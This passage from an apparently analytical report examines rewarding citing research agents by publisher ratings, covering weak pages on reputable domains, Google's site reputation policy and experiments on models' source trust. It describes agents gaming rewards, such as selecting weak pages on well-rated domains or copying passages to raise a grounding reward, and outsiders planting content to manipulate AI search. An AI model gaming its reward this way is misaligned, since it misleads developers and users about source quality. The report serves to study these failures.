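CJR cites a *New York Times* report that a public relations firm paid a *Forbes* contributor $600 in 2013 to publish a positive story about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. An agent that cited such a story would get the same source score as one that cited an investigation by the magazine's own reporters. Ratings based on public trust wouldn't solve the problem, because Americans trusted *Forbes* more than the Associated Press in a YouGov survey that CJR describes, with similar levels of trust among Democrats and Republicans.

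Sponsored articles carry a label, but readers can miss it. *Forbes* lets companies pay to place articles, and CJR reports that some of these carry only a small "brand contributor" tag beside the author's name. When a reporter showed one paid page to *Forbes*'s communications chief, he called it "an example of bad labeling". A snippet that begins in the middle of the article wouldn't include the tag, so neither the agent nor the judge that scores support would see it.

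Affiliate sections review products and earn a commission when a reader buys one. Wordtracker's *Google tightens site reputation abuse policy* relays a report by the search consultant Glenn Gabe that Google penalised two such sections, Forbes Advisor and CNN Underscored, in late 2024. The penalties don't mean the reviews were wrong, since Google objected to pages that exploited the host's standing in search results. CJR also describes Forbes Advisor as having its own dedicated journalists. Still, a score that CNN earned for its news reporting is weak evidence of the quality of its advice on mattresses.

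Press releases reach readers through news sites, specialist distribution services and accounts on content platforms. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a network of promotional accounts on three Chinese platforms and set aside 345 accounts that mainly published car makers' press releases. A press release, like other company documents, is better evidence of what the company announced than of whether its product works.

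Opinion pieces pose a different problem, because good newspapers publish them deliberately. Columnists and guests, such as those who wrote some of the BBC's entries, have more freedom than reporters. Under NewsGuard's criteria, a newspaper gets a higher score for labeling its opinion pages clearly. The reward then applies that score to the opinion pages as well, without using the labels that help human readers.

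Students, members of the public and attackers can all be the source of pages on university and government sites. Google describes "page injection", in which hackers add new pages to a legitimate site while its existing pages show no sign of a problem. It also gives the example of an educational site that hosts sponsored reviews of payday loans, written by a company that distributes the same page to other sites. Both are illustrations, not named cases, but they matter because several scoring systems described earlier give academic or government domains the maximum score. SourceBench's rule, for example, would give a payday loan page on a .edu address 5 out of 5.

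In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts about it on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post papers before other scientists have reviewed them. The team stated outright in at least one paper that it was made up, and credited the papers' funding to the "Galactic Triad". By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were telling users about the condition as if it were real. Some scientists also cited the papers.

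Osmanovic Thunström had expected AI systems to give the preprints little weight. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she thought the blog posts were more likely to get through. The chatbots may have learned about the condition in training or found it by searching, so the case does not show how a research agent would have chosen its sources. It does show the weakness of a domain score, because excluding Medium would have removed the blog posts from the reward, but the preprint server would probably have counted as academic. The hoax now has a Wikipedia article, which is presumably a much better source on bixonimania than the papers were, yet the converted MBFC ratings in the earlier audit would give Wikipedia only 0.46.

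Finally, a whole domain can change owners. The Hairpin was an independent site run by women that stopped publishing in 2018. Search Engine Journal reports that its domain expired in 2023 and that a Serbian DJ bought it and filled it with AI-generated articles. He told *Wired* that he wanted the domain's authority and reputation. Some of the old articles stayed up under invented male bylines. Google had removed the site from its results by March 2024, but a rating set that nobody updates would have kept The Hairpin's old score, if it had one.

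### Google's policy as evidence of scale

Google faces the same problem because it too judges pages partly by their domain. According to its current policy, it generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of its domain. Publishers found that outside material ranked better on their sites than it would elsewhere, and search professionals call the resulting trade "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation).

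In March, Google (2024) announced rules against this practice and the abuse of expired domains. In November it tightened the first rule, so that a publisher's involvement in producing the content was no longer a defence. Google also doesn't take a site's own account of how it produced the content at face value (*Updating our site reputation abuse policy*, 2024). Human reviewers enforce the rule through manual actions, which are penalties against a particular site or section. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* (2026), enforcement in Europe began in January 2025.

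Publishers objected to Google's spam policy. Stanciuc's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) explains that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary sources of income for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that limits the power of the largest technology companies. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affects "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money.

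Google faced a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It had offered changes by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), and they took effect on August 30 under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Manual actions under the policy no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. The Commission welcomed the change and will monitor how Google applies it, Mint's *Google changes Europe spam policy* reports.

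Google and the Commission disagreed about whether the practice was abusive, but neither treated it as rare. This is good evidence that outside material is widespread on respectable news sites, but weaker evidence of how many pages are involved, because Google has not published a count and says its human reviews happen on "rare occasions".

Under the policy, Google also judges why a page is on a site rather than whether it is accurate. Google says it would probably act against an anonymous article about cannabis oil that a business publication had copied from a seller, but would probably leave alone a coupon section that a publisher helps to edit. It exempts press release services, opinion pieces, forums and articles that one newspaper reprints from another. A designer who copied Google's list of penalised sections would therefore miss much of the weak material described above. Because the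 penalties now depend on the searcher's location, an agent trained on searches from Frankfurt may find pages that the same agent would not find from Virginia.

### How an agent could come to prefer the weak pages

An agent can learn to use weak pages without recognising that they are weak. Suppose that eight attempts at a question all claim that vinegar dissolves kidney stones. Seven cite the supplement seller, whose rating is low. The eighth happens to add a well-known publisher's name to its query, and cites an affiliate article it finds on that publisher's site with the same claim. The judge finds the claim fully supported in all eight, so if the reports are otherwise equal, the eighth gets the highest reward because of its source score. GRPO strongly reinforces the eighth attempt, as with the lone Reuters report in the Kenyan milk example, and the query that found the affiliate article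 becomes more probable.

Over many groups, the agent may learn to look for support on well-known sites whenever its first source has a low rating. This helps when the claim is true, since the search often turns up a better page, but when the claim is doubtful, the agent finds the few pages on a good site that are wrong.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A highly rated domain has 10,000 pages, of which 5%, or 500, are weak. A particular doubtful claim appears in 1 in 20 of the weak pages and in 1 in 1,000 of the sound ones, perhaps in an old article that nobody updated. The search can therefore find:

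- 500 × 1/20 = 25 weak pages that support the claim
- 9,500 × 1/1,000 = 9.5 sound pages that support it

The weak pages make up 25 / 34.5, or about 72%, of the pages that support the doubtful claim. If sound pages deserve a score of 0.95 and weak ones 0.20, the domain's average is 0.91, which is an accurate rating of the site. The pages that support the claim average only 0.41, but the reward for citing each one is 0.91.

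The table gives the share of supporting pages that are weak. This depends on the share of all pages that are weak and on how much more often weak pages support the claim than other pages do.

| Weak pages on the domain | Claim 50 times as common on weak pages | 10 times as common | Equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 34% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |

When a site's sound and weak pages support a claim equally often, as with the date of an election, the agent's citations are as good as the site as a whole. Their quality falls only for doubtful claims, where a reader most needs a good source. A random audit of an agent's citations could miss this drop if most of the agent's claims are uncontroversial.

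The rating carries some information even in the first column. On a bad domain where 40% of pages are weak, 97% of the pages that support the doubtful claim would be weak, compared with 72% on the good domain. But a designer who sets a reward of 0.91 for citing the good domain is assuming that its share is closer to 5%.

These figures assume that the agent settles on the claim before looking for support. An agent that reads widely before it writes would also find sound pages that contradict the claim, and a rubric that covers the point would penalise the error. Search ranking also matters, because a search engine might rank the sound pages higher or favour an affiliate article whose writer chose a headline to match common queries.

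### Outsiders who want to be cited

In the example above, the weak pages already existed for other reasons, and training led the agent to select them. Nobody tried to deceive it. Outsiders can also place material on a site so that AI systems will cite it, but this is a separate problem that can affect any agent, including one whose reward ignores publishers.

Tang and colleagues measured one commercial operation of this kind. They attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts that presented themselves as news outlets or experts, although those on the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers. The team asked nine AI search products and assistants for recommendations in product categories that the network targeted. Of the retrievable pages that the AI products cited, 4.5% came from the network's known accounts. The share rises to 20% when any page that names the client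 is included, but some of those pages are genuine reporting. Both shares would probably be much lower for questions outside those categories.

Most of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, but among those for lesser-known clients, 17% promoted health products and 14% financial services. A domain rating can't distinguish these accounts from honest ones on the same platform, because the address shows only the platform's name. Tang and colleagues conclude that examining each article's text isn't enough either, and that defenders need information about the accounts and how they coordinate.

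The reputation of the host can make planted material more effective. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one test page on each of 56 subjects with little reliable coverage. The planted material appeared in 31% of the responses from three AI search products, and in 42.3% when the team used more visible sites. The products attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. The experiment did not involve a reward for publisher ratings, and a site's visibility reflected its age and search-engine indexing as well as its reputation.

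A reward based on domain ratings would probably make both problems worse. If agents learn to look for support on well-rated sites, advertisers and propagandists will value placement on those sites more, and publishers can charge more for it. Each placement then adds a weak page that an agent can select, even when it is researching a topic the advertiser never considered.

### Remedies and their costs

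The most direct remedy is to rate subdomains or sections separately. Google already does something like this in its rankings. According to Search Engine Land's *Google site reputation abuse policy now includes first-party involvement*, Google's systems may treat a section that differs starkly from the rest of a site as a standalone site. A rater could use the same criteria, checking whether the section resembles the rest of the site in appearance and quality, whether somebody takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

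NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, so rating five sections of each would take about 175,000 ratings, many for sections that hardly matter. A developer could start with the 100 domains its agent cites most, which would take about 500. The program would still miss some hosted pages if it checked only the address, which doesn't always show who wrote a page, so it would also have to read the page's description of its author. Publishers also reorganise their sites. CJR reports that *Forbes* deleted a commercial section after a reporter asked about it. If new sections inherit the domain's score, a publisher can recover that score for weak pages by moving them to a new address. Google closed this loophole in its own policy by stating that moving content within the same site does not resolve a violation. If new sections start without a rating, the designer again has to choose a default.

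Excluding hosting platforms takes much less work. A designer can remove the twelve domains that Lin and colleagues set aside, add others such as Substack and ResearchGate, and treat everything on them as unrated. This prevents a single score from covering millions of unrelated authors, but it removes credit from good pages, such as a broadcaster's report on YouTube, a security researcher's WordPress blog or a politician's own post. On blogspot.com and wordpress.com, most authors have their own subdomains, so a rater could assess the important ones individually. Exclusion does not solve the problem for *Forbes*, a university or any other site that mixes its own work with other people's.

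Using the rating only as a minimum, through the gate described earlier, would weaken the agent's incentive to favour famous publishers but would not reduce the selection of weak pages within each publisher. A weak page on *Forbes* passes the gate as easily as a strong one. A low minimum also admits more domains of middling quality. If 20% of a domain's pages are weak, 93% of its pages that support the doubtful claim in the example would be weak, and the agent would get full credit for citing them.

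Checking a random sample of the cited pages addresses the problem most directly, because it assesses the page that the agent used, but it is also the most expensive remedy. If training used 9,000 questions, with eight reports per question and 20 citations per report, it would produce 1.44 million citations, and checking 1% of them would mean reading 14,400 pages. If three analysts read each page, as Ad Fontes Media has them do for each article, and each analyst needed 20 minutes, the work would take 14,400 hours, or about eight years for one full-time employee. A language model could do it in a day or so, but it would make errors that the agent might learn to exploit.

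Rare checks may not deter an agent even with severe penalties, because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one report in eight cites a weak page and escapes checking, its normalized reward can be as high as +2.65. If a checker catches it, the normalized reward is about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. On average, the agent would still gain from citing the weak page unless checkers caught it more than half the time. A designer could keep large penalties large by not dividing by the standard deviation, but then the few reports that were caught could dominate the training.

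Sampling is a more practical way to monitor the agent. A developer could take 400 of the agent's citations and 400 random pages from the same domains, in the same proportions, and have people judge them all without knowing which are which. At an hour per page, this would take 800 hours. If 5% of the random pages and 15% of the cited ones were weak, the gap would be nearly five times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should oversample contested claims, since the effect may not appear among easy ones. They should also repeat the comparison during training to see whether the gap grows.

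## Controlled experiments: how models respond to source ratings

No published study appears to have trained a citing agent on NewsGuard, MBFC or PC1 scores and then checked the pages it cited. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing about a source, such as its label or name, and measure how a language model responds.

### Swapping labels while the evidence stays the same

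*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies models that receive a claim, several pieces of evidence and a trust label for each source. Its TrustSwap test swaps the HIGH and LOW labels and leaves every text and source name unchanged. The models always pick their most likely next word instead of sampling, so any change in an answer comes from the labels.

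Each answer gives a verdict (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to decide), a confidence from 0 to 1, and whether the model needs to search further. Su and colleagues argue that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict, and that labels should affect only the confidence and the request to search, because labels can be wrong or out of date.

The 1,584 claims come from three existing datasets: 984 real-world claims with web evidence, 400 claims whose sources often conflict, and 200 scientific claims. A hand-made list of about 150 domains labels journals, government bodies and wire services HIGH, mainstream news MEDIUM, and tabloids and social media LOW. Labels for many other domains come from MBFC's credibility ratings. The swap doesn't change MEDIUM labels, so the test reveals little about how a model would choose between two ordinary newspapers.

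Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but many verdicts also changed. The table covers the main setting, the 984 real-world claims with a neutral prompt, and includes only cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap.

| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversed | Changed to or from "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
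| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Across the three datasets and two prompts, the swap changed between 4% and 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. It changed between 16% and 50% of Veri-R1's, though the prompt format was unfamiliar to that model.

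One claim was that US immigration officers had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. The trained 4B model answered that the evidence supported the claim when the labels were HIGH, but that there was not enough information when the same figures and web address had LOW labels.

Some people would defend that change, since a careful reader who learns that a source is unreliable may decline to rule, but reversals are harder to defend. One reversal involved the claim that mourners at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis had not practised social distancing. When the label on a Facebook item was raised from LOW to HIGH, the same model switched from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The second verdict was correct, so the low label had apparently led the model to discount relevant evidence.

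Telling the models not to let labels decide the verdict made results worse in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the trained 4B model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. However, nearly all the changes were abstentions, and the prompt also advised the model to ask for more searching when its only evidence came from low-trust sources, so the test did not isolate the effect of the instruction.

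### How training changed the influence of labels

The GRPO training in this study ran for only 25 steps on 311 claims. The reward covered answer format, verdict correctness and evidence citation, and had no term for trust labels. Yet the training raised the 8B model's share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%. The share also rose in the other five combinations of dataset and prompt, and in all five repeated training runs. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. In the 4B model, the effect was small and varied in direction.

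Every training claim with a LOW source had "refuted" as its correct verdict, and every claim with another correct verdict had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore earn reward by answering "refuted" whenever it saw a LOW label, without reading the evidence.

This pattern may explain part of the increase, but not all of it. A model that had learned the shortcut should switch from "supports" to "refutes" when labels fall. At 8B, however, reversals became rarer, and all of the increase came from abstentions. The trained 8B model also answered "not enough information" for 26% of claims, up from 16%, so it may have become more likely to abstain in general.

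Su and colleagues next added trust to the reward of the 4B model, using four terms:

- 0.3 for confidence and search requests that follow the labels and the strength of the evidence
- 0.2 for confidence that matches whether the verdict is correct
- 0.4 for agreeing with a separate model that judges whether the evidence supports the claim
- a penalty of 0.3 for disagreeing with that separate model when a LOW source is present

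The share of changed verdicts was 9.7% with these reward terms and 8.9% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. It was 8.8% with a version that also rewarded abstaining on weak evidence. Both rewards had seemed to work in single pilot runs, but the improvement disappeared when the team trained five models of each kind. A developer who tests a publisher reward on one training run could be misled in the same way.

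The extra terms probably failed because they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The models already adjusted their confidence and search requests to the labels, so they had little to learn there. None of the terms compared a model's verdicts on the same evidence under different labels, so a model could earn the trust reward and still base its verdict on the labels.

Training on swapped labels addresses this. Each claim appears twice, once with its original labels and once with the swapped ones, and the correct verdict is the same both times. Supported claims also appear with only LOW sources, so a LOW label no longer guarantees that the claim is false. Each version forms its own GRPO group.

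This lowered the share of changed verdicts at 4B from 8.9% to 7.8%, or from about 72 per run to 66, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in four of the six settings, where it ranged from 7% to 35% of the original rate. It also appeared when the team removed the labels entirely, a change the model had not seen in training. But reversals did not become rarer, and 23 of the 29 claims whose verdicts had changed most persistently still changed in every run.

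For the 8B model, the share fell from 15.0% to 14.7%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The training may have been too weak, because this model trained for the same 25 steps as the smaller one but at a quarter of the learning rate. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The models in this study saw a label beside each source. An agent trained with a publisher reward would see no ratings and would have to learn from its scores which sites raise them. It would recognise those sites by their names and addresses, so a model's existing preferences among them also matter.

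### Preferences that models already have

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers. The researchers showed each model pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have treated the outlets equally. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured particular outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones.

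Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Each model chose one of three articles on each event. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices. When the team put the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning articles, most models chose those articles more often. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist coverage.

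A model may therefore have a political bias towards some outlets before any publisher reward takes effect. To find out whether the ratings add to this bias, a developer would need to compare the trained agent with one that had the same training without the ratings.

Some of the models' existing preferences vary by subject, while a domain rating does not. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% for papers on computer vision. A rating set gives the journal the same score for both subjects, so training on it could weaken this useful distinction.

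Preferences also depend on how the source is identified. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. The outlets a model ranked highly when asked directly also often differed from those it favoured when choosing between stories. A judge model's domain scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what the same model would cite as an agent.

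A model's preferences among famous outlets may already resemble professional ratings. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between a model's preferences and MBFC's factual reporting scores. The comparison covered only eight news brands, so the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to almost 1. The largest disagreement was over the *Daily Mail*, which the model treated as mildly credible but MBFC rates low. If this result holds more widely, a publisher reward would mainly change how an agent treats less familiar sites, where ratings are scarcer.

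*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 models with invented sources, so that the reputations of real ones could not affect the results. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible sources' information could reverse that preference. An agent that has learned to favour good publishers might therefore still adopt a falsehood that it finds on many less credible sites.

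### Invented websites with known credibility

Nobody knows the true credibility of every site on the real web, so Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four small internets and set the credibility of each site themselves. The internets had 77 websites with 15,476 articles about invented laws, companies and events. About 43% of sites got credibility scores between 0.1 and 0.4, and the rest between 0.6 and 0.9. The agents never saw these scores and had to judge sources from the articles.

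Each agent could run any number of searches within 100 rounds, and its instructions warned that some sources were unreliable. In half of the trials, the researchers added one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available.

| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
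| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The agents hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 used its tools 6.6 times per question with it and 6.5 times without it. In one example, at least four independent articles put the maximum fine under an invented law at $2.5 million. The false article, on a low-credibility site, put it at $8.7 million and cited a nonexistent study. GPT-4o read only the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some attempts, GPT-5 also read true articles and still chose the false figure.

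People who used the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were fair. That comparison used only 50 questions, and people's instructions warned more strongly than the models' did that plausible articles might be false. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right even without the false article, which suggests that the set-up didn't suit every model.

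The experiment shows the problem clearly but doesn't test publisher ratings as a remedy. As with the vinegar page, a reward that checks only whether a source supports the claim would give full marks for citing the false article, whereas a reward based on the researchers' own scores would penalise it. Real ratings are less reliable than those scores, which determined how each site was written.

The invented web also has no sites of middling credibility. Shah and Ozgur left them out because models in early trials struggled to distinguish them from good and bad sites. Expert raters also often disagree about such sites on the real web.

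### Weighting search results by type of source

A developer can also apply source scores to the search results instead of the reward. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a fixed number for its type of source:

| Type of source | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
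| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated content | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated content | 0.30 |

An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.24, while a government page with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.36 and ranks above it. The researchers chose these values by judgement and did not check them against independent ratings.

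A test of the method used ten medical queries and 120 documents, ten of which contained false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The share of false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 top-five results, and it rose for two queries.

The gain in relevance is therefore much larger than the protection against false documents, even though all the false documents carried low multipliers. Relevance here meant being on topic, regardless of source, so much of the gain may have come from the reputable documents in the collection happening to be more relevant. False documents with misleadingly good source labels were harder to push down. A weak page on a well-rated domain would benefit from the domain's rating in the same way.

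The researchers varied the multipliers on four of the queries. Ranking by similarity alone gave 50% relevant results for these queries. The share rose to 55% with a gap of 0.25 between the highest and lowest multipliers, and to 80% with either the original gap of 0.65 or a gap of 0.89. A larger gap helped up to a point, but the four queries had only 20 results in total, so 55% and 80% are 11 and 16 documents. The researchers also kept the source types in the same order throughout this test, so it doesn't show the effect of, for example, placing news above government.

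A reward based on publisher ratings could be similarly sensitive to the rating scale. If one rating set spreads publishers from 0 to 1 and another puts nearly all of them between 0.6 and 0.85, the same formula will give the agent a much stronger incentive to cite highly rated publishers with the first set.

### Rewarding independent sources and the handling of conflict

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, reward the way an answer uses its sources together. Their system, CSEG, has a judge model work through up to six checks and stop at the first failure:

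1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Those documents trace back to at least two independent origins.
4. The answer notices any conflict among the sources.
5. It summarises agreement without overclaiming, or attributes each side of a conflict to its sources.
6. If there is a conflict, it weighs the sources' authority, date and internal consistency sensibly.

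An answer's score is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Publisher authority therefore affects the score only when sources conflict, whereas an average of domain ratings counts it for every citation.

The third check is whether the cited pages have independent origins, which publisher ratings don't measure. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness test. In 33% of them, the cited pages traced back to too few independent origins. For example, five respected newspapers that reprint the same agency story would all earn high ratings, but together they provide only one piece of evidence.

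The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 200 steps, using a small judge model's score as the only reward. The search results were fixed, so the model learned only how to write answers from them. A different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored 512 answers from before training and 512 from after. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19% to 40%.

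Much of the improvement came from more answers passing the first check. The number that failed to cite a relevant document for the main claim fell from 186 before training to 20 afterwards. Among the answers that passed this check, the average rose from about 3.9 to 4.3. The share of all answers that stopped at the third check, because their sources were not independent, rose from 24% to 34%. Some of these answers would probably have failed an earlier check before training, and some sets of search results contained only one independent origin.

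Zhao and colleagues state that the score measures how answers use evidence, not whether they are true, and they report no gain in factual accuracy. The separate judge makes it less likely that the model merely exploited quirks of the reward model. But both judges applied the same six checks, so neither could detect whether changes that raised the score made answers worse in other ways.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that a reward can rise without the answers improving. The study trained models with a reward for sentences that the retrieved passages support. The models learned to copy passages, and the reward rose. Two judge models compared whole answers and did not prefer those from any standard training method to the untrained model's. A method that gave credit only for sentences the model had written itself did better than the others, but only matched the untrained model. The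 average publisher rating could likewise rise without real progress, so someone would still have to check the pages and the answers.

### How far these experiments can stand in for the missing one

*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent with GRPO and rewarded queries that used search operators, such as "site:" to restrict results to one website. The instructions named Wikipedia and Chinese government sites as examples of trusted domains. The agent readily learned the rewarded habit, and its use of operators rose from 10% to 75%. On four sets of 512 questions, its accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points above that of its closest web-searching rival, a difference that could be due to chance.

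This makes it plausible that an agent would quickly learn to search well-rated sites if doing so raised its reward. It also shows that a large change in searching can accompany a small change in accuracy. But the search operators included date limits and word exclusions as well as site restrictions, and nobody compared the quality of the pages before and after training.

The table compares what each experiment tested. It includes ToE, the fact-checking system with a bonus for authoritative sources, because ToE's reward is one of the closest to the proposed one.

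| Study | Information about sources | Used in a training reward? | Could the model search? | Main result measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Trust labels, partly from MBFC | In some versions | No | Changes in verdict |
| Khan and colleagues | Outlet names | No | No | Choice of article |
| Shah and Ozgur | Credibility set by the researchers | No | Yes | Correct answers |
| Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon | Fixed multipliers by type | No | No | Relevant and false search results |
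| Zhao and colleagues | Independence, conflict and authority | Yes | No | Judged use of evidence |
| Dai and colleagues | Search operators | Yes | Yes | Correct answers |
| Wang and colleagues (ToE) | A model's label for authoritative sources | Yes | Yes | Correct verdicts |

Su and colleagues' trust rewards come closest to using professional ratings, since MBFC provided some of the labels. But their models received fixed evidence, so they could not look for better-rated pages. The agents in the studies by Dai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues could search, but their rewards did not use professional ratings.

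Together, the experiments are good evidence that models respond to the identity of a source as well as to its text. The evidence that training can unintentionally strengthen this response is weaker, because the increase appeared in one 8B model trained on a few hundred unusual claims. The experiments can't show whether a NewsGuard or PC1 reward would make cited pages more accurate. They also can't show whether an agent would learn to find the weak pages on good domains, as in the earlier example of selection, because testing that requires an agent that chooses its own pages under a publisher reward.

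A direct test would train agents from the same starting model with and without publisher ratings, and have people judge the cited pages without knowing which agent chose them. It would need several training runs of each kind, because the pilot results of Su and colleagues disappeared. One of their short 4B runs cost about $15. Training a research agent on live search would cost far more, but a first test with a small model and a fixed collection of real web pages could be fairly cheap. A third group of agents, trained on the same ratings shuffled at random among publishers, would show whether any benefit came from the ratings themselves.
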